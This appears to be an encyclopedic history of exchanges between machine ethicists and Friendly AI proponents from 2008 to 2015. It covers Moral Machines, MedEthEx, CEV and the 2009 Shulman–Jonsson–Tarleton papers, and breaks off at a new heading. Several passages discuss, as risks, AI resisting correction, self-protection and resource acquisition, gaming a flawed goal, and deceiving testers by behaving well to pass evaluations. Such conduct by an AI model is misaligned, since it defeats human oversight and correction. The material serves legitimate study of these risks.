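# How machine ethicists responded to superintelligence and Friendly AI, 2008–2015

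## What machine ethics and Friendly AI were by 2008

Machine ethics, or machine morality, is the academic field that studies how to make machines act on moral considerations. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI whose benevolent goals remain stable while it improves itself, and for the project of building such an AI. Yudkowsky, an American researcher without a university post, pursued this project at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit he co-founded in 2000 that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

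Machine ethicists and Friendly AI proponents both wanted machines that behave well toward people. Between 2008 and 2015 they discussed each other's ideas in a small number of books, papers and workshops. Those exchanges are hard to follow without knowing each side's earlier positions. The two groups already differed on almost everything, from the kind of machine they had in mind to who funded them.

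### Machine ethics

Machine ethics came together as a field around a symposium in November 2005, one of the Fall Symposia of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI research. AAAI listed three chairs, one philosopher and two computer scientists: Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen. The symposium was part of a project that the US National Science Foundation supported under SGER, its scheme of small grants for exploratory research.

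In their statement of purpose for AAAI, the organizers distinguished the new field of machine ethics from computer ethics. Machine ethics concerns how machines behave toward people and other machines, while computer ethics covers what people do with machines, including issues of hacking, privacy and software ownership. The organizers also wrote that autonomous machines without an ethical side were arguably "at the root of all fear concerning machine intelligence". The AAAI (2005) proceedings contain 19 papers, on subjects including Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a mobile robot with utilitarian ethics, and the legal status of a nonbiological machine.

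Machine ethics was mostly about ordinary machines. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) began with the driverless trains then running at airports and in several city metros, and asked how such a train should choose between a track with five workers and a track with a child. They also described how a credit card company's computer had blocked Colin Allen's card at a Californian gas pump because it found no purchases along the way from his home. That was a nuisance, but a medical system could deny someone an operation in much the same way. Allen, Wallach and Smit dismissed the idea that robots would enslave or exterminate people, and wrote that they were "not futurists".

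Allen and two colleagues coined the term "artificial moral agent" (AMA) in 2000 for a robot or program that takes moral considerations into account when it acts. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) distinguished two stages in the development of such agents. The first, operational morality, is enough for a simple system, whose designer can foresee every option and program the right response. A system that meets situations its designers did not foresee needs the second, functional morality, which is a limited capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them on its own. Functional morality still falls well short of full moral agency.

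James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted out the different things that people might mean by an ethical machine. He published the classification in 2006, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated it with examples:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar qualify, because they reduce the need for slave boys as riders.
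- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, in its design. A cash machine checks that the funds are there and pays out the right amount.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's example was Asimov's robots, which consult their laws (do no harm to humans, obey them, preserve yourself, in that order) before they act.
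- A full ethical agent can do this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

Moor advised the field to aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and to stop at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". This let researchers work without first settling whether a machine can be conscious. Moor thought the lack of common sense knowledge was the most serious obstacle, but he expected a robot could still do well enough in a limited setting, such as handing out aid after a hurricane. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a popular version from 2009, he added the growing use of drones in warfare as a reason nobody could avoid the subject.

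*Artificial morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach, set out three strategies for building an explicit agent, and Wallach discussed their difficulties in a later article. In a top-down approach, the designer programs in a moral theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule. The designer then has to decide whose morality to use, how to settle conflicts between rules, and how to stop the machine from calculating consequences forever. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns or evolves moral behavior, much as a child does through experience and correction. This is slow, and it is unclear what goal the learning should serve. A hybrid approach combines the two.

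### A medical adviser that weighs duties

The best-known early system came from the organizers of the 2005 symposium. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen began with a program named Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Jeremy scored the pleasure that an action would bring each person from −2 to 2, multiplied the score by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and added up the results. This was easy to compute, but a strict utilitarian sum can favor killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

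They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which a person should satisfy unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross had left no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger. The team's next program, MedEthEx, learned one for a single medical dilemma, in which a health worker must decide whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

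Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each of the two actions gets a score on each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). With three levels of possible harm, three of possible benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has 18 cases. The team gave the program four of these with the answers ethicists favored. In one, a patient refuses a lifesaving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the worker should accept the refusal. In another, a patient refuses safe surgery that could transform his life, the doctor believes he is depressed, and the worker should try again to persuade him.

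The program used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that cover all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It compared the two actions duty by duty and learned how large an advantage on one duty outweighs a disadvantage on another. The resulting rule was that the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. This rule also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases.

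An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. A man with a high fever refuses a drug out of a passing fear. Without the drug he will probably suffer some harm, and the drug has no other benefit.

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | 0 | −2 |

Under one part of the learned rule, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 point higher on nonmaleficence and no more than 2 points lower on autonomy. "Try again" meets both conditions, so the worker should try again. If the fever passes and the man still refuses, for reasons he has thought through, accepting his refusal scores +2 on autonomy instead of +1, and "try again" is now 3 points lower. Under another part of the rule, any action that scores 3 points higher on autonomy is preferable, whatever the other scores, so this one-point change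 means the worker should accept the refusal.

This is a small achievement, and its makers presented it as a first step. A human has to supply the facts behind the scores, and there are only 18 answers. The method also needs ethicists to agree on the training cases, so the team chose medicine, where ethicists agree more than they do elsewhere. The program interested the Andersons because it had made explicit a principle that was only implicit in the experts' judgments. It is a hybrid in the previous section's terms, since the duties come from theory and their relative strength comes from cases.

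The Andersons later put the same rule into EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to notify a doctor. They considered EthEl an explicit ethical agent in a minimal sense. That same year, Moor still called the explicit ethical robot "futuristic at the moment". These differing judgments suggest that the middle of Moor's scale fitted real programs only loosely.

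### Friendly AI

Friendly AI began from a much older speculation by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good considered a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

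Later writers used the term superintelligence for a machine much more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Accounts of the intelligence explosion usually start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle the full range of tasks that people can, rather than one narrow task. The singularity, a term that the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized in 1993, is the point at which such machines transform the world, though many authors use it for the intelligence explosion itself.

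Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, took up Good's proviso at nearly book length. He defined Friendly AI by its outward behavior, as a system that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition was meant to hold for far more advanced machines too, because an AI that can rewrite itself and add hardware might surpass humans very quickly. A solution therefore must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would fail once the AI improved. A cautious designer should also assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force.

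Yudkowsky discussed a stock objection in which an AI is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replied that the story shocks the audience because they already know this is unfriendly. People use a great deal of mental machinery to make that judgment, and if an AI could fully understand that machinery, its designers might not need to settle for crude rules.

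In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for a Friendly AI. The machine should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It should act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. The appeal was that no group of programmers would impose its own moral opinions on the future. But the proposal gave no algorithm for computing what humanity would want.

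Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, brought the argument to academic readers in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He warned against imagining an AI with human motives. An AI could destroy people without hating them, he argued, because it could use their atoms for something else. He also distinguished technical failure, in which the AI does not do what its programmers intended, from philosophical failure, in which it does but they intended the wrong thing.

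### The two projects compared

| | Machine ethics | Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machine assumed | Robots and software with growing but limited autonomy | AGI that improves itself into a superintelligence |
| Time horizon | Systems in use or close to it | No fixed date, then possibly a very fast change |
| Harm feared | Bad decisions in particular cases | Loss of humanity's whole future |
| Method | Moral theories and training cases, tried out in small programs | Theory of goals, worked out before the machine exists |
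| Institutions | Universities, AAAI, journals, public research grants | SIAI, its own publications, private donations |

Most of the other differences follow from the first row. Moor's answer to an ethical robot that misbehaves was to repair it. The Andersons likewise expected their rule to get some cases wrong and planned to refine it each time. Both plans are sensible for a machine that stays weaker than the people around it, but they fail for one that can stop people from correcting it, which is the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. On his assumptions, the machine's goals have to be right, or at least able to correct themselves, before it becomes powerful. A machine ethicist who did not share those assumptions had little reason to accept this requirement, and could fairly point out that Friendly AI had no working program.

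### An early overlap: Bill Hibbard's paper

Bill Hibbard, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tried to bring superintelligence to the machine ethicists at the very start. The paper he submitted to the 2005 symposium, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, shares the Friendly AI premise of an explosive rise in machine intelligence. Hibbard (2005) argued that human societies have moved toward equality partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence, and that superintelligent machines would end that equality. They could do every job more cheaply than people, and while a human can know about 200 others well, a machine might know everyone and so be able to manipulate whole economies and elections.

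Hibbard wrote that people cannot redesign human motives but can choose those of machines. He wanted machines to value the long-term life satisfaction of all humans and to give priority to the least happy, a principle he took from the philosopher John Rawls. His main demand was for a broad public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, backed by treaties.

The symposium rejected the paper. Hibbard blamed poor reviewing in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, but noted that the organizers had invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. The paper is not in the proceedings, and the publication list on his SSEC project page has nothing between 2004 and 2008. It is unknown whether he presented the poster.

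There is little evidence that the rejection was a refusal to discuss superintelligence. One reviewer objected mainly to sweeping statements, such as the claim that intelligence is "the ultimate source of power in the world", and to the idea of settling ethical disputes by a political process. The symposium also accepted a paper by the logician Selmer Bringsjord on the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that future technology might make humans unnecessary, although Bringsjord wrote it to rebut the warning. However, Hibbard reported that a paper on similar practical dangers by a well-known writer on AI ethics was also rejected.

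He also objected on technical grounds that nearly all the papers on implementation expressed ethics in logic. An intelligent mind, he wrote, learns from rewards and may come to override rules that someone has written in. His description of the papers was slightly too broad, since the proceedings include a proposal to draw ethics from statistics. But his worry that learning could undo a machine's programmed rules was close to Yudkowsky's concern with keeping its goals stable.

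Yudkowsky nevertheless became one of Hibbard's sharpest critics. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested that machines first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In his 2008 chapter and his blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard had already answered a version of this objection, about smiling dolls, in a 2005 paper, where he called it absurd to think that a superintelligence would be worse than humans at telling people from dolls. But a machine that had learned to value smiles could prefer the doll even if it knew that the doll was not a happy person. Hibbard replied that machines would have to keep relearning what counts as human happiness, and he had by then moved on from fixed recognition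 of expressions. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard treated Friendly AI as a fairly easy theoretical problem whose main difficulties were political.

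## Wallach and Allen's Moral Machines and their replies to Friendly AI advocates, 2007–2012

In November 2008 Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, an introduction to machine ethics for general readers by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Wallach was an ethicist at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Allen taught philosophy of science and cognitive science at Indiana University. Some critics complained that the two had neglected Friendly AI, and Wallach and Allen replied in 2012.

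### Wallach at the 2007 Singularity Summit

Wallach knew people who worried about superintelligence well before *Moral Machines* appeared. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), he recalled taking over a Yale working group on technology and ethics that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had helped to start. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence*.

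In September 2007 Wallach spoke at the Singularity Summit, a public meeting that SIAI convened in San Francisco. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, announced his talk in *Wendell Wallach on the Singularity* (2007). The talk was titled "The Road to Singularity", with a subtitle that mentioned "technological thresholds" and "bioethical broad jumps". Tal Galili's 2007 list of the recordings also shows Wallach on a panel with two AI developers, Barney Pell and Sam Adams.

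The other speakers gave Wallach a good view of how varied the singularity's proponents were. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported from the meeting for the magazine Reason and put the audience at about 600. Yudkowsky told them that people used the word "singularity" for three separate ideas:

- Accelerationists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, extrapolate from the exponential growth of information technology and expect the singularity before 2050.
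- The event horizon school follows Vernor Vinge in holding that people cannot foresee a world with minds greater than their own.
- The intelligence explosion school follows I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

Yudkowsky added that none of these ideas requires the others, so a person can reject Kurzweil's curves and still take Good's argument seriously. This point matters for much of what Wallach and Allen later wrote.

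Bailey also described a talk by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that a self-improving AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, and so might compete with people. Many of the developers, including Adams, thought the best way to create an AI was to raise it like a child. Machine ethicists were discussing the same idea under the name "bottom-up design".

### The case for starting with functional morality

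Wallach and Allen argued in *Moral Machines* that machines already needed functional morality. Engineers were building systems too complex for any designer to predict their response to every new input, and some of those responses could hurt people.

Wallach and Allen's main example was the North American power blackout of 2003, in which control software at power plants started shutdown procedures and left almost no time for a person to intervene (page 18). They also predicted that a computer acting without human oversight would cause a "catastrophic incident" within a few years (page 4), as Beavers pointed out in *Moral Machines* (2009), a review for the magazine Philosophy Now. The publisher's press release, which Wallach and Allen (2008) posted on their blog, urged people to think about the morals of machines "long before we have created true artificial intelligence".

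Wallach and Allen argued that for the practical job of designing an artificial moral agent, "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter" (page 68). This was their answer to the objection that a machine without consciousness or free will cannot be moral. They added that human understanding and consciousness evolved as solutions to particular challenges, and that other solutions might exist (page 69). Beavers noted that Wallach and Allen also proposed a moral version of the Turing test to judge whether such a machine had succeeded.

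Wallach and Allen charted progress on two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. As Wallach explained to the Future of Life Institute, a hammer has neither, and a thermostat has a very small amount of each, because it can react to the temperature and switch the heating on. Operational morality, functional morality and finally full moral agency lie further out. The chart suggests that machines will pass through the middle of the range before reaching full moral agency, which gives engineers time to learn from each stage. Friendly AI proponents doubted that development would go this way.

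Most of the book is about how to build such machines. Wallach and Allen concluded that programming in a moral theory was "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions" (page 215), and they preferred a hybrid of programmed principles and learning. Their model for the hybrid was virtue ethics, which focuses on good character rather than rules or consequences. They also wanted machines to have something like emotions, social skills and an understanding of people's minds. One candidate design was LIDA, a computer model of human cognition whose general-purpose components for perception, feeling and decision-making might also support moral judgment.

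### Superintelligence in the last chapter

Wallach and Allen left superintelligence to the last of their twelve chapters. In December 2008, Wallach read from this chapter to a futurist audience in Florida, at a Terasem Movement colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons." A journal published the talk as Wallach (2010).

The chapter opens on pages 189–190 with invented headlines, including one about robots marching on Washington for civil rights and another about a United Nations debate on banning self-replicating AI. Wallach and Allen then introduce Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected human-level machine intelligence between about 2020 and 2050. They trace these forecasts to the assumptions that the mind is a kind of computation and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, will continue for decades. They complain that articles on how to build moral decision-making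 into machines are "a drop in the proverbial bucket" compared with the amount written about speculative futures.

The next section covers the singularity and how to ensure that AI at least as intelligent as people will be friendly to them. The rest of the chapter covers legal liability and rights for robots, then public policy. Wallach and Allen are discussing how to hold a machine responsible by page 204, so the section on superintelligence can fill at most about 15 pages. The main text ends on page 218 with the epilogue, *(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics* (2009).

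In the passages that Wallach read aloud, he and Allen call the questions of whether robots could themselves be liable or deserve rights "futuristic compared to the aims of this book", but say they do not want to ignore a discussion that others have begun. They expect demands to restrict or ban research on sophisticated AI long before any legislature considers rights for robots, and they say officials will then have to separate real social problems from "speculative projections". Wallach raised the same doubt when he told the audience that projecting the arrival of human-level AI was not enough, and asked, "How do we get from here to there?"

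This opening is a fair criticism of accelerationism, since a forecast based on computing power needs both assumptions. But Good's argument doesn't depend on either, because it requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, regardless of how it works or when it arrives.

In the talk, Wallach also listed "friendly AI" as one of several names for the field that he and Allen had mapped, alongside machine ethics, machine morality and "robo-ethics". Some Friendly AI advocates briefly treated them as the same field too. Michael Anissimov, a blogger close to the Singularity Institute, called *Moral Machines* the first published book exclusively about Friendly AI. J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher who had also spoken at the 2007 Summit, objected in the Foresight Institute's *First machine ethics book* that his own *Beyond AI* had come out in 2007. Hall disputed only which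 book was first, but "exclusively" was a bigger mistake, because little of *Moral Machines* concerns superintelligence.

### Six strategies for harmless robots

A month before publication, Wallach and Allen posted a short article on their blog with six strategies for keeping robots from harming people, and rated most of them for their chance of success. The Wallach and Allen ratings were as follows:

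| Strategy | Chance of success | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep machines in "stupid situations", where designers can predict the results of every action | Extremely low | Engineers already build less predictable systems, and customers want them |
| Keep dangerous weapons away from machines | Too late | Cruise missiles and Predator drones already exist |
| Program in rules, such as the Ten Commandments or Asimov's laws | Moderate | Rules conflict, though they can work in very limited settings |
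| Program in one principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number | Moderate | Every such principle is disputed, and applying one takes enormous knowledge and computing power |
| Educate the robot like a child | Promising | Learning methods are still very limited, so this needs breakthroughs |
| Give the robot empathy, emotions and skill at reading social cues | No rating | This would help with rules, principles and education, but is not enough alone |

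One example was a semi-autonomous cannon that killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 others in October 2007. Another was a robot that had a rule against letting people come to harm but might not recognize that a surgeon raising a knife over a patient was helping.

Wallach and Allen meant the list for systems "built today, or in the near future". They wrote that engineers were far from building robots that could rival human intelligence, and that nobody could know whether such robots were possible. They expected developers to spend the next five to ten years working in limited settings such as finance, medicine and home help. Developers could try different strategies in each setting and later combine the most successful ones in more sophisticated robots.

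Like Moor and the Andersons, Wallach and Allen relied on people being able to correct a machine's mistakes. None of the six strategies deals with a machine that can change its own goals or resist correction, including the most promising one, teaching a machine like a child. A child has a human brain, as its teachers do, so it tends to generalize from their examples in roughly the way they intend. A machine might learn something different from the same examples, as Yudkowsky argued in his objection to Hibbard about smiling faces. The owner of a household robot would soon notice such a mistake, but Yudkowsky thought it could be fatal in a superintelligence.

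### Two reviews with opposite complaints

Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia who had worked on artificial moral agents since the early 1990s, reviewed *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2009. He called the general framework excellent but thought Wallach and Allen were too quick to give up on programmed principles. Two computer scientists, Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, had already written a logic program that applied the principle of double effect, which distinguishes harm that a person intends from harm that is only a side effect. People could also follow the reasons behind such a program's choices.

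Danielson made three more criticisms in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, all of them about present technology:

- **Scope.** Wallach and Allen used the word "(ro)bots" for both physical robots and software. Some control systems have to act within seconds, as in the blackout, but a program that collects personal data from the web does not. Treating them alike could give data companies an excuse for avoiding human oversight.
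- **Autonomy.** Wallach and Allen assumed that the machine should decide for itself, and so passed over other ways of making it safe. An elevator never has to choose whom to run over, because its shaft keeps people out of the way. A surgical robot works under the close control of a surgeon.
- **The human model.** Human morality is general and treats all moral agents as equals. A robot for one task may need much less, and a military robot cannot claim a right of self-defense as a soldier can. Danielson suggested dogs as a better model, since people trust them to follow some rules while their owners remain responsible.

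Danielson did not discuss superintelligence, and his alternatives would be hard to apply to it. Walls, remote control and responsible owners all depend on people being more capable than the machine they control. His point about autonomy is still useful to anyone worried about advanced AI, because it raises the possibility of not building the autonomous machine at all. Wallach and Allen had given a similar idea, keeping machines in predictable situations, almost no chance.

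The other review came from Peter McCluskey, an investor who followed the debate about AI risk. In *Book review: Moral Machines* (2009), on his blog, he wrote that the book was mostly an accurate survey but that Wallach and Allen had no way to tell which of the competing moral theories were right. He also called the book "complacent about the risks of superhuman AI".

McCluskey's example was an argument, which he said Wallach and Allen mentioned, that any AI would value humans because their diverse ideas would help it search for new ones. He asked what would stop such an AI from altering human minds to make them more diverse. This is a strong objection, because an AI that values people only as a source of varied ideas has no reason to leave them as they are, or to keep them at all once it finds a better source. McCluskey thought Wallach and Allen missed this because they focused too much on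 human-like minds.

Both reviewers objected to the human model. Danielson wanted machine ethicists to think about agents simpler than humans, while McCluskey wanted them to think about much stranger and more powerful ones.

McCluskey also thought the book was confused about Friendly AI advocates. By his account in the *Book review*, Wallach and Allen wondered whether the advocates were trying to calm people's fears about AI, whereas he had seen them consistently try to make AI researchers more afraid. In Yudkowsky's case, the published record supports McCluskey, since Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was a warning about AI. But the name "Friendly AI" sounds more like a promise than a warning, and the confusion is also understandable in someone who had attended the 2007 Summit. According to Bailey, Peter Voss, the founder of the company Adaptive A.I., told the audience there that AI could end poverty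 in developing nations and help people make good moral choices.

### Allen's 2011 essay and Jonathan Dancy's objection

Allen returned to the singularity in *The Future of Moral Machines* (December 2011), an essay for The Stone, the New York Times's philosophy series. In the opening, he wrote, "I am skeptical about the Singularity." He objected that its believers assumed a lot, above all that intelligence is a process of computation. The optimists among them also believed that superhuman machines would be "essentially friendly to human beings". Allen thought Friendly AI would require considerable scientific progress on several fronts. The National Humanities Center, a research institute in North Carolina, hosted a discussion of the essay on its website.

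Allen supported his skepticism with work in neuroscience and cognitive science, which he said had undermined the idea that the mind is a digital computer. But the same research was producing better simulations of intelligent agents, and these would increasingly control real machines. He therefore also disagreed with colleagues who treated moral machines as a joke because machines "do only what they are told to do".

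Allen criticized accelerationism, as he and Wallach had in the last chapter of *Moral Machines*. He described people who predict a singularity from the doubling of computing power every 18 months, and optimists who expect it to go well. Yudkowsky did not share that optimism, and had spent a decade arguing that a superintelligence would not be friendly unless somebody solved a hard problem first. He and Allen agreed that scientific progress was needed.

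One reply to the essay came from Jonathan Dancy, a moral philosopher known for particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles because a feature that counts in favor of an action in one case may not count in another. Dancy told Allen that it was a mistake to want machines to follow moral principles. He argued that people want machines to do what a wise person would do in a new situation, and that no set of rules describes this. His example was negligence, which American law leaves to juries because there are no general criteria for it. Dancy thought a neural network might learn such judgment from cases, as children do. If so, engineers might copy the skill from one machine to another, which is impossible with people.

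Allen replied that he was sympathetic to particularism and that he and Wallach had written approvingly about its affinity with neural networks (pages 122–123 and 132 of the book). He treated principles such as maximizing welfare as rules of thumb that point to things that often matter. He also agreed that moral judgment was no easier to build than the rest of intelligence, and saw this as one reason enthusiasts were too optimistic about AGI. But he read Dancy as saying that nobody should even try to build machines with subtle judgment, and he disagreed. He would need a much more detailed case about the risks before giving up on something more limited than full moral agency. Dancy answered that he had meant only machines that follow principles, so the two were closer than they first seemed.

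This exchange bears on Yudkowsky's proposals, though neither participant mentioned them. If Dancy is right, nobody can write down a correct moral goal as a short formula and then prove that a machine will keep it. CEV partly avoids this difficulty because it does not start from a list of principles. Dancy's alternative creates a different safety problem. A network that has learned its judgment from cases may give no reasons that people can check, and engineers who copy it to other machines also copy any hidden mistakes.

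### The 2012 reply

Allen and Wallach summarized *Moral Machines* and replied to objections in "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?", their chapter in the MIT Press collection *Robot Ethics* (2012). One objection was that they had not given Friendly AI its due, and they answered it directly in two paragraphs.

In the first, they attribute the neglect to differing expectations. Most computer scientists were busy with basic challenges and expected slow progress, while others believed that human-like and superhuman systems would arrive in the near future. Allen and Wallach wrote that two separate groups had formed around these expectations to make robots and software safe. These were the machine ethics community and the "singularitarians", with SIAI as the main example, who were concerned that AI systems smarter than humans could threaten humanity's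 existence. In 2008 Wallach had listed Friendly AI as another name for his own field, so he and Allen had come to see a division that he had earlier passed over.

Allen and Wallach discuss SIAI's mathematical models for predicting the development of AI and Yudkowsky's project of "motivationally stable goal systems". They write that these would clearly be valuable for artificial moral agents if anyone developed them. But they question whether anyone will, and what other "technological thresholds" engineers must cross before they could use the results. They compare this with machine learning, which they say nobody doubts would help machines acquire moral skills, but until sophisticated methods exist, "discussing their application is speculative". They end by noting that more projects now offered the two communities a chance to collaborate, which they encourage.

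The reply is friendly and concedes a good deal, since Allen and Wallach accept that stable goals would be useful even for the modest machines they had in mind. It also explains well why they wrote the book they did. But they only report that the two groups disagree about the future and then proceed on their own group's view, without arguing that its expectation of slower progress is right.

### Whether there is time to wait

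The obvious objection is that researchers who wait for the technology before working on its goals may have too little time left. Whether they do depends on how long the research takes and how much warning people get. If it takes 20 years to learn how to keep a machine's goals stable, and people can recognize the approach of AGI only 10 years ahead, researchers who start at the first clear sign will finish 10 years too late. If the research takes 10 years and the warning comes 20 years ahead, waiting does no harm, and researchers gain from knowing what kind of machine they are dealing with.

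Nobody in 2012 had good evidence for either number. Allen and Wallach had some reason to distrust the more optimistic forecasts. Bailey quoted Voss as saying in 2007 that AI would arrive "quite likely in less than five years", and those years were nearly over when the reply appeared. But a bad forecast does not show that AI is far off. In 2008 Wallach and Allen had written that it was impossible to know whether machines could ever rival human intelligence. Anyone who takes that uncertainty seriously cannot rule out having little warning, and the harm from being unprepared would be far greater than the cost of some early research.

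Wallach and Allen used much the same reasoning to defend their own field. They wanted work on functional morality to begin even though full moral agency might be a long way off, and they called educating a robot like a child promising even though it needed breakthroughs. The cases differ because functional morality would be useful in trains and hospitals even if nobody ever built an AGI, while much of the value of Friendly AI research depended on someone building one. This is a good reason for a machine ethicist to choose functional morality over Friendly AI, but it does not make Friendly AI research premature.

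Allen and Wallach were right that talk of applying a stable goal system to an AGI was speculative, because no AGI existed. But researchers can study the theoretical question of whether a program that rewrites itself can preserve its goals before anyone builds an AGI.

A better argument for patience is that early theorists may study the wrong kind of machine. Much of Friendly AI theory concerned agents that pursue an explicit goal, and a real AGI might work quite differently. In that case, researchers would learn more from experiments on weaker systems than from mathematics. But these lessons may not carry over, because a much more intelligent system might deceive its testers by behaving well in order to pass, which a weak system cannot do.

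The disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines will improve. Wallach made this point to the Future of Life Institute in 2019, recalling that machine ethicists had expected a "relatively evolutionary course", while the Friendly AI group had started by considering very capable machines. He still described the singularity as "speculative" in the abstract of *A dangerous master*, a talk at the University of Waterloo on the subject of his 2015 book.

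In the same 2019 interview, Wallach discussed a problem with regulating technology that the writer David Collingridge had identified. A technology is easy to change early on, when people do not know what it will do, but by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. Wallach had social media in mind, but the problem is also a reason not to wait for AGI before working on its goals. The gradual approach had not yet produced many of the lessons it promised, either. Eleven years after *Moral Machines*, Wallach answered "There really isn't much" when the Future of Life Institute interviewer asked for examples of machine ethics in working systems.

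## Two 2009 conference papers that put superintelligence to machine ethicists

Three years before Allen and Wallach replied to the Friendly AI advocates, Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton brought superintelligence to an academic audience with two short papers in the proceedings of the Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference, held at the University of Tokyo in October 2009. One examined what machine ethicists assumed about the machines they studied, and the other a moral theory that some of them considered programming into machines. MIRI lists both among its publications.

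The conference was a reasonable place to look for machine ethicists. Its organizers invited papers from philosophy, computer science, robotics and media arts, according to the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP), and the conference had a special track on the ethics of robots. Wallach and Allen's blog had carried the call for papers, *CFP* (2009), in June. But the two papers were short. Each takes up three pages of the proceedings, and Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists both at under 2,000 words.

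### What machine ethicists assumed

In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) described the typical subject of machine ethics as an agent that is more autonomous than current machines but less autonomous than humans, is developed incrementally, and works within a human society. They accepted that these assumptions suit the near future and make it much easier to design a desirable agent. They objected only that the assumptions need not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities. They thought researchers should study such machines in advance because their impact could be very large.

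This was a fair description of the field. Wallach and Allen had limited their six strategies to present or near-future systems, and Moor and the Andersons planned to repair machines that misbehaved. The description was also more polite than McCluskey's charge of complacency, because it included the concession that machine ethicists were right about the machines they had in mind.

Limited abilities make a machine easier to check. MedEthEx had only 18 cases to decide, so an ethicist could read every answer. A more capable machine has more options than its designers can list, and some of these will satisfy its goal in ways that nobody intended. Suppose a hospital gives a scheduling program the goal of reducing complaints. A simple program can only rearrange appointments, but one with human-level abilities could also make the complaint form hard to find, or persuade unhappy patients that nobody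 will read their complaints. The goal is flawed in both cases, but the simple program can do little harm in pursuing it.

Incremental design gives engineers time to correct mistakes, as long as each version is only slightly more capable than the last. If engineers need a year to find and fix a flaw, and a new version arrives every two years, they can keep up. But machines might design their own successors, as Good expected. If a new version then arrives every month, a flaw will pass through a dozen versions before anyone fixes it, and tests on the early versions will be poor evidence about the later ones. Sudden jumps in capability are possible even without better designs, since the owner of one human-level program could copy it onto thousands of computers.

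Human society restrains even agents with bad goals. A selfish shopkeeper usually gives the right change, because customers and courts would punish cheating. But such restraints, like the walls and responsible owners that Danielson recommended, work only on agents weaker than the society around them. If a superintelligence could outwit owners, courts and armies, people could rely only on its goals.

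The argument is much stronger for superintelligence than for a single machine at human level. Societies already contain billions of human-level agents, some of them malicious, and one more would not overwhelm the police. Human level matters mainly because of what might follow, such as mass copying or rapid improvement. A machine ethicist could reply that neither is certain, but Shulman and colleagues claimed only that the assumptions might fail and that the stakes were high enough to plan for this.

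### The free variables of consequentialism

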